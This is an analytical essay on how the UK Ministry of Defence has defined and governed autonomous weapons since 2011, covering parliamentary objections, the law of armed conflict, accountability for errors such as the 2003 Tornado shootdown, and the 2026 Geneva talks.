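DCDC's high bar is defensible. Manufacturers used "autonomous" loosely, and a low bar would include weapons that few people find alarming. Examples are Phalanx, the naval gun from which C-RAM derives, which entered service in the 1980s, and even mines, which the Red Cross regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A term that covers both mines and thinking machines is little help to people worried about thinking machines. DCDC could also argue that the question of whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill arises only once machines can make decisions.

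The definition's high bar may suit a philosophical discussion of machine agency, but it is a poor basis for the ministry's promise not to develop autonomous weapons. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that such a promise could "appear progressive" while placing no limit on what Britain built, because any feasible weapon would count as automated and the promise did not cover automated weapons. In *Lords AI committee*, the group warned that Britain might adopt weapons that chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control and still fell outside the ministry's definition.

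### The 2017 version

DCDC kept both definitions in JDP 0-30.2, the doctrine that replaced the note in 2017. The only changes to the wording were that "pre-defined" lost its hyphen and "higher level" gained one. In the new doctrine, the UK Ministry of Defence stated openly that the terms were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons" and to its interpretation of international law.

The text around the definitions changed much more. The 2017 commentary no longer mentions self-awareness, and DCDC consistently classed C-RAM as automated. DCDC reused an example from paragraph 507 of the note, in which a drone searches an area and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. But it dropped the note's next point, that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. DCDC had also become more sceptical about the technology,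 even though neural networks had greatly improved. In 2011 it wrote that autonomous systems were not yet achievable, and in 2017 it thought them unlikely "for many years, if at all".

The promise changed as well. In paragraph 508 of the note, the ministry said that it "currently" had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the chain of command and control over weapons. That promise did not depend on the definition of "autonomous", so it covered the tank hunter. In 2017 the ministry said instead that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, which ruled out very little. It also pledged that the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control as an absolute guarantee" of oversight, authority and accountability.

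The pledge of human control applied to every weapon, whatever its label, so the critics overstated their case if they meant that the ministry had accepted no limit at all. But the limit was loose. DCDC explained that where a weapon has an automatic mode, a person is always involved in setting the parameters. On that reading, a drone may still be under human control if someone tells it which area to search and what kind of vehicle to attack, then stops supervising it.

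DCDC kept an ethics discussion in 2017, but in a very different form. Having mostly asked questions in 2011, it now remarked that moral issues "would normally be discussed elsewhere" and set out to "debunk" what it called the mythology of the subject. It listed and responded to three arguments against drones: that their use is illegal or kills too many civilians, that their operators are a detached "PlayStation" generation, and that they lower the threshold for conflict. It told personnel who faced such arguments to give "only factual comment".

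Some of the responses are reasonable. DCDC cited a parliamentary committee that had visited a Reaper squadron and found the crews strongly aware of the consequences of their decisions. But it also wrote that there was "no evidence" that drones had lowered the threshold for going to war, although Walsh and Schulzke had published a little such evidence two years earlier. DCDC quoted a more careful judgement from a University of Birmingham commission, which expected no such effect in Britain "as long as Parliament plays its proper oversight function".

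None of the three arguments is about machines that choose their own targets. DCDC left out the comparison between a school bus and a tank, the point that a robot cannot hate, and the question about the Terminator. It kept the note's discussion of accountability almost word for word, including the warning that systems become less predictable as their missions and surroundings become more complex.

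### Parliament's objections

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’* reports that these included the US and most of NATO. The committee feared that a lack of clarity would let Britain drift into using increasingly autonomous weapons. It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to bring the definition into line with other countries' within eight months.

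The UK Government replied in June that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition", noting that the UN group discussing autonomous weapons had not agreed on one. A ministry answer on Parallel Parliament gives the same reason. The lack of an agreed definition did not address the committee's objection that Britain's unusual position was itself making agreement harder, and the American definition was available as a model.

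DCDC had already begun to loosen its position. In May 2018 it published a concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming*, with a short annex on the word "autonomy". As Article 36 explained, the annex distinguished several uses of the word. In technical discussions, even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous. In ethical and legal discussions, the word implied agency, which no machine had, and DCDC placed its official definition in this category. For other purposes, DCDC found it more useful to treat autonomy as relative, depending on how far a machine could carry out a given task. This improves on paragraph 206 because it allows C-RAM to count as autonomous in a technical discussion but not in an ethical one. Article 36 welcomed the change as subtle but significant.

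By December 2023 the official definition had lapsed. A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published *Proceed with Caution* that month and complained that Britain had no working definition, which it found surprising, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. In evidence to the inquiry, published by UK Parliament, Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, said the government seemed awkward about the term "autonomous weapons systems" and more comfortable with "AI-enabled" ones. Enemark also thought the government had made a good start on policy.

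The committee proposed two definitions. A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. This is close to the American definition. A partially autonomous weapon has varying degrees of autonomy in critical functions such as identification or engagement.

The ministry rejected both in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), published that February. Its main reason was political. People who wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and the ministry considered this a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to use legal agreements to hold back responsible countries while ignoring the agreements themselves. It also objected that the committee's wording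 concerned what a system could do, whatever controls its users applied, so a ban on that basis might cover a weapon that its users had prevented from acting autonomously.

The objection about controls has some merit, since a gun with an automatic mode does not become more dangerous if its crew never turns the mode on. The political reason is more doubtful. A definition may well help campaigners in treaty talks, but it does not commit a government to giving up the weapons it defines. The US has used a broad definition since 2012 without accepting a ban, and its directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons.

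The House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, quoted the ministry's reasons and disagreed with them. Earl Attlee took the ministry's side, arguing that a definition might exclude developments that nobody had foreseen. Another speaker answered that the lack of a definition allowed the government to say that it neither had nor wanted fully autonomous weapons. The same complaint had applied to the high bar, because outsiders cannot check the government's claim whether ministers define autonomous weapons so that none can exist or decline to define them.

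The ministry is not known to have adopted a definition by December 2026. Its working position, given in the 2024 reply, is that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". It intends to secure this through human involvement suited to the context at every stage of a weapon's life, and it opposes autonomous weapons that would operate without that involvement.

The ministry's position has changed more than its refusal suggests. It now treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and accepts that a fast air-defence system might need more of it than a weapon in a city. In 2017 Britain had no intention of developing autonomous weapons, but by 2024 the ministry had agreed that personnel need proper training before they "operate or are given operational command of" them.

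### How the forecasts turned out

DCDC's predictions about when machines would meet its standard for autonomy look inconsistent. It planned in five-year epochs, the first running from 2011 to 2015. In paragraph 612 it expected civilian researchers to make the early breakthroughs in self-aware systems, probably "within the next 2 epochs". In paragraph 623 it considered true artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that could think at least as well as a person, "unlikely before the next 2 epochs".

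The two statements agree if "before" is read literally, but conflict if it means "before the end of". The two epochs after the then-current one ran from 2016 to 2025, almost exactly the range in paragraph 508, where DCDC reported a consensus that artificial intelligence was more than 5 and less than 15 years away.

That range ended in March 2026, and the consensus has held up well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than 12 years after the note. By late 2026 the best general-purpose models matched or outdid skilled people at a wide range of intellectual work, though people still disagree about whether this counts as thinking like a human. DCDC's 2011 view has held up better than the doubts it expressed in 2017. It was also right that civilians would develop such AI first, although the example it gave was Japanese research on care for the elderly.

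A more modest forecast in paragraph 602 also came true. DCDC expected computers to learn to recognise "difficult" objects, such as one person in a crowd, over the next two epochs, and thought the civilian photography market would probably drive this. London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition on a crowd in 2016 and began using it in regular operations in 2020.

In paragraph 311 DCDC predicted that drones would eventually find and attack moving targets independently, "with appropriate proportionality and discrimination", but probably not much before 2030. Part of this has already happened in Ukraine, where many drones now carry software that takes over for the last stretch of an attack when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. A person has usually picked the target beforehand. Kateryna Bondar, in a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies,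 found that this software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets with AI running on a small commercial computer. This account comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and it does not establish how often the drone chooses the right target. The ability to find and attack a moving target has therefore arrived about five years earlier than DCDC forecast. Nobody has shown that these drones can judge whether an attack is proportionate or reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, so that part of the forecast is still open.

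The V2U is not autonomous by the 2011 definition. It can choose between targets without human oversight, and its individual actions may be hard to predict, but it does not understand its commander's intent. General-purpose AI agents come much closer to doing so. An agent built on a large language model can take a goal in ordinary English, work out what the user probably meant, compare ways of achieving it and carry on for hours without supervision. That meets most of paragraph 205, at least for work on a computer. The main exception is DCDC's expectation that overall activity would be predictable, since agents sometimes pursue a goal in ways their users never intended.

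Paragraph 206 is harder to apply because there is no accepted test of whether an agent is self-aware. No general-purpose agent has shown that it can understand an air battle as well as a pilot. In September 2023, however, a more specialised AI flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The AI's aircraft carried safety pilots, and the US military has not said which side won.

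An armed drone controlled by a capable AI agent might well be autonomous even by the 2011 definition. The ministry's old promise would then rule out a weapon that someone could build, but the ministry has dropped the definition on which that promise depended.

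## Can a machine lawfully and morally decide to kill, and who answers for it?

A weapon that picks its own targets is subject to the same law as a rifle, whether or not anyone calls it autonomous. In paragraph 502 of the UK Ministry of Defence note, DCDC divided that law into weapons law, which determines whether a weapon and its normal uses are lawful, and targeting law, which determines whether a commander may use it on a given mission.

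Most of the rules are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their First Additional Protocol of 1977, which DCDC misdated to 1997. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objects. If they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must assume so. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Killing two farmers to destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town would probably be lawful, and killing two hundred to destroy a parked lorry would not. The Protocol gives no figure for the cases in between.

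Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In Britain, DCDC's legal team carried out these reviews. Shields credited the same team with chapter 5, so the team's opinion there of what would be lawful had practical weight.

### C-RAM and the "small technical step"

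DCDC saw little difficulty with a Reaper, because its pilot makes the same checks as a pilot in a cockpit, provided the sensors show enough to judge by. An automated aircraft would have to make the checks itself, which DCDC expected to remain a "severe technological challenge" in all but the simplest situations.

In paragraph 504, DCDC gave two reasons why the C-RAM gun could lawfully fire by itself: a person would react too slowly to stop incoming fire, and preventing the damage from that fire would justify any harm the gun was likely to do to bystanders. The second reason is an ordinary proportionality judgement, which people make before they switch the gun on. The first is weaker, because lack of time explains why an army wants an automatic gun but cannot make an attack lawful. If it could, it would also excuse a machine that fires at people in a fast enough war. C-RAM is still one of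 the simple cases because a mortar round is always a military object and has nobody inside. The main dangers are therefore falling debris and a friendly aircraft that the radar mistakes for a rocket.

DCDC went much further in paragraph 507, where it discussed the "small technical step" of letting a drone fire without asking a person. It said this would be "entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and had followed the rules of engagement.

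DCDC largely retracted this in the next paragraph. It said that testing and certifying the software would be slow and "extremely expensive", and that a machine would probably need artificial intelligence to resolve the ambiguities in distinction and proportionality. The step is small only in engineering terms, as a matter of connecting a sensor to a trigger. A drone may recognise a tank by its shape, but proportionality also depends on who is in the house next door and on the tank's importance to the battle at that moment, which no camera can show.

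Paragraph 520 is difficult to reconcile with paragraph 507, where DCDC wrote that the human in the loop had "before now, been a legal requirement which we now see being eroded", and gave C-RAM as an example. If the law did require a human in the loop, it would be illegal for a drone to fire without one, however good its software was. No treaty contained a general requirement of that kind in 2011, and none does now. The two paragraphs are consistent only if DCDC meant that complying with the law had required a human in practice, because nothing else could make the necessary judgements. On that reading, the requirement disappears once a machine can make them. But then C-RAM is not an example of erosion, because its crew makes those judgements in advance and the gun makes none.

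### Does the law need a human judge?

In *Killer Robots*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Boillot (2013) called DCDC's idea of the law "rather naïve". DCDC had treated distinction and proportionality as hard problems that a good enough machine would solve. Boillot replied that they have no such solution. Nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage, so each decision is a moral judgement by a person who could have decided otherwise. These decisions also shape the law, as people argue over them and repeat them until they become custom. A machine could add to the law's authority by obeying it only if it were able to choose to break it, and nobody wants a machine that is free to commit war crimes.

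A defender of DCDC can answer that a human still makes the judgement, only earlier. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty stretch of desert for twenty minutes has already decided that any tank there is a lawful target and that few civilians could be near it. The drone carries out that decision, much as a guided missile does after launch. A witness to the Lords inquiry into AI weapons made this argument in evidence published by UK Parliament, saying that the military could codify what a weapon can and cannot do so that a commander could use it with a "very low, albeit not zero, probability of error". The Protocol's wording also fits this view, because it places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

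A commander can foresee enough to make the judgement their own when a machine operates for twenty minutes in a desert, but not when it operates for two days in a city. Boillot accepted similar reasoning for anti-missile guns, whose operators understand the sensor and control where and when it runs, but complained that DCDC had set no limits on place or time. The campaign group Article 36 wanted a person to have adequate information about the target area, start each attack by a positive act, and answer for the result. The remaining disagreement is about how long a period and how large an area one human decision may cover, which existing law does not settle.

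### The school bus and My Lai

Even a lawful machine might be wrong to build. In paragraph 520, DCDC gave the argument against it that a school bus and a tank are the same to a robot, "merely algorithms in a programme". The robot does not know why it is attacking and cannot imagine the consequences, so it cannot take responsibility for them. The example is out of date if taken literally, since cheap image-recognition software can tell a bus from a tank, but DCDC's point was that the difference means nothing to the machine, which will act on a label even when it is wrong.

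Noel Sharkey had been warning about such weapons in the press since 2007, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In paragraph 521, DCDC cited the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey now chairs, as an example of scientific support for a ban. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey argued more fully that a programmer needs a precise definition of a civilian, but the Protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Where fighters wear no uniform, soldiers have to rely on their understanding of what people are doing, for example when they see children forced to carry empty rifles or insurgents burying their dead. On proportionality, Sharkey separated the easy problem of choosing the least damaging weapon, which software could already help with, from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all.

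In paragraph 521, DCDC made the opposing case that a robot cannot hate and that anger cannot drive it to a massacre like the one at My Lai in Vietnam. American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed people there on 16 March 1968. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had turned this argument into a design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), with funding from the US Army. Arkin started from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, whose conduct even an imperfect robot could improve on. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging property needlessly, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect.

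In Arkin's design, the robot proposes an attack and a separate program, the "ethical governor", checks it against rules that engineers have drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The governor blocks the attack if it breaks a prohibition or if no order requires it. Otherwise, the governor looks for a weapon and firing position that would keep the expected civilian harm within bounds, and blocks the attack if it finds none. The robot can also risk holding its fire, because it has no life to protect.

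My Lai is an awkward example for this argument. Fear and revenge played a part, but soldiers also killed because their officers told them to. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they kept killing. Arkin's governor could in principle also prevent unlawful killing, by blocking the order. But whoever controls the robots could remove the governor, and the robots would then carry out an order to destroy a village.

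Arkin's proposal also depends on the robot having accurate information, and recent wars suggest that bad information is the larger problem. In February 2026 an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people by Iran's count, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed out-of-date target data, because the building had once been part of the naval base beside it. It was unclear whether AI had helped choose the target, but an ethical governor working from the same data would probably have approved the strike.

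The same newspaper reported in April 2025 on an Israeli AI tool that analysed phone calls to locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023. The tool gave only an approximate location. The strike killed Biari and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. People had approved the attack, so keeping a person in the loop did not prevent the harm.

That person may also trust the machine too much. In the clearest experiment on this, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers aerial images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. An AI adviser then gave random advice. When the advice contradicted their decisions, the volunteers changed their minds in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell sharply. They were not trained officers and no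 lives were at stake, but the result is a reason not to treat human approval as a safeguard in itself.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

In paragraph 510, DCDC assigned legal responsibility to "the last person to issue the command authorising a specific activity". It recognised that this assumes the machine stays predictable after the order. Predictability falls as missions and surroundings become more complex, so on a long mission the responsible person must keep supervising. DCDC inferred that an armed aircraft would need a two-way data link, though not necessarily a continuous one, and a log of authorisations and decisions for any later inquiry.

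These requirements conflict with one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. DCDC said in paragraph 520 that an autonomous aircraft has the advantage of "back-up options" if its data link is disrupted, but an aircraft that uses them to continue an attack does so without a supervisor.

DCDC also let designers off too easily. It thought their responsibilities would end once the authorities had certified the aircraft, but it said certification would cover only the safety of the aircraft itself, such as whether a weapon damages it on release. Designers of a faulty target-recognition system would therefore escape responsibility once the aircraft was certified, even though certification had never covered target recognition.

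A British loss in the Iraq war shows the limits of DCDC's rule. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

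Under paragraph 510, the person who authorised the launch is responsible. But the inquiry traced the mistake largely to earlier decisions by other people. The Patriot's criteria for recognising this kind of missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so its crew had limited information about nearby air traffic. The army had also trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. As DCDC's reasoning suggests, a proper data link to headquarters might have prevented the deaths, and a log helps investigators. But it would still be unfair to blame only a soldier who had a minute to decide using the information on a screen.

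DCDC asked in paragraph 521 whether a programmer would be guilty of a war crime if a system error led to an illegal act, and where the intent would come from. A programmer who made an honest mistake would generally not be guilty, because the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and such a mistake involves neither. The state remains responsible for what its forces do and may owe compensation.

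The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon did. He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his view, the programmers are not at fault if they warned that the machine would make its own choices, and the commander is not at fault because he neither ordered the killing nor could have predicted it. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

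The Tornado case supports Sparrow's point about the last person in the chain, but other people had set the criteria, sent the battery out without its equipment and designed the training. Commanders who use a weapon they know to be unpredictable also risk other people's lives, and can fairly answer for that as a drunk driver does. Sparrow's argument then applies only to cases in which everyone took proper care and the machine still did something terrible. Such cases are possible, but people also accept that nobody may be to blame when a well-maintained airliner crashes.

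The ministry has since assigned responsibility to a chain of people rather than to DCDC's last commander. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive usually called JSP 936, states that a system's behaviour "is not solely the responsibility of the operator". Named people must answer for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. This fits the Tornado case better, though the more people share responsibility, the easier it is for each to blame the others. The ministry also admitted that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, and it relies on testing instead. The log that DCDC wanted might therefore record what a machine did but not why.

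### British promises since 2011

In paragraph 508 the ministry had ruled out weapons that operate without human intervention, but only "currently". Lord Astor, a defence minister, repeated this in the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 and added that the operation of weapons "will always—always—be under human control". But in the same exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2013), he said that some naval defences could work in automatic mode after sailors had set the parameters. He was already using "human control" in the loose sense that DCDC gave it in the 2017 doctrine. Boillot quotes a more careful written answer from earlier that month, in which Astor said that no planned "offensive" system would attack targets without a human involved in the command decision.

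In June 2013 the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt repeated Astor's assurance. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), he also accepted a definition of the weapons almost identical to the American one. In November 2014 Astor gave the most demanding account of British practice, saying that a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons in British operations. His answer, reproduced in Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*, described current practice and did not commit later governments to anything.

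Jeremy Quin, another defence minister, later used looser wording. He dropped "currently" but said only that Britain had no intention of developing systems that operate "without any human intervention" in the chain of command and control, UK Defence Journal reported. Read literally, a single human act at any point in the chain would satisfy that statement.

The UK Ministry of Defence's current policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry justified the second option with a version of DCDC's argument about C-RAM, using the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic weapons.

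In the same document, the ministry said that weapons without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the basic principles of the law of armed conflict. In paragraph 507, DCDC had thought an attack without human authority could be entirely legal, but the change is smaller in practice than it looks, because somebody would have set the parameters for DCDC's drone too. The ministry's AI ethics panel at the time included Richard Moyes of Article 36 and David Whetham, the ethicist DCDC had quoted in 2011. The ministry said the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

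JSP 936 is the nearest thing to the policy on "acceptable machine behaviour" that DCDC called for in paragraph 521. Staff must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the riskiest projects need approval from the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, from ministers. The directive pays special attention to AI in weapons. If a system in service behaves outside "acceptable bounds", staff must withdraw it pending review. For the directive's own purposes, the ministry also reused much of the 2011 description of an autonomous system but dropped the requirement to understand intent, so existing machines may qualify as autonomous.

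But the ministry refused to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It called the directive an "aiming point", with many of the supporting tools still in development. Britain therefore has a policy on who must approve a machine's behaviour and how they should test it, but no public rule on how long a weapon may search for targets or whether it may ever select a person. The ministry's unpublished weapons reviews may contain such limits. DCDC had called for the ministry to act "quickly", but after thirteen years the ministry has met that call only in part.

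The government wants more of these machines. In Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the minister Luke Pollard said that the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 had recommended greater use of autonomy and AI. For the army, the review proposed a mix of 20 per cent crewed platforms, 40 per cent reusable drones and similar systems, and 40 per cent expendable weapons. DCDC had predicted in paragraph 520 that the wish to save manpower would lead to one operator overseeing several aircraft. The more machines one person oversees, the harder it will be to give each target the attention that Astor described in 2014.

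In April 2026 Pollard said that the ministry "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). Another ministry answer on Parallel Parliament shows how little this excludes. In it, the ministry said Britain had no intention of developing "fully autonomous" weapons, then described how it would keep humans involved "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

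### The Geneva decision

International rules might set firmer limits. Since 2024 a group of government experts in Geneva had been drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. By September 2026, 76 states, including a majority of the treaty's parties, wanted to start negotiations from the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

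On 21 November 2026 the parties to UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to spend two more years on a text. The Science Diplomat, in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026), treated this as the start of work on actual rules after 13 years of discussion. The Associated Press, in a report ABC News published as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), judged that efforts to set firm rules had stalled. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a 2028 deadline but governments left open whether the result will be legally binding, as Russia and the US had resisted making it.

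Britain was not among the seven states that had proposed opening negotiations, but it did not block the outcome, which required consensus. The result suits its 2022 policy, which favours "norms of use and positive obligations" and names the Geneva group as the main forum. The ministry also said there that it wanted states to agree on the characteristics that would make it "inherently impossible" for a weapon to comply with the law. A list of those characteristics would come closer to what DCDC asked for than anything the ministry has published.
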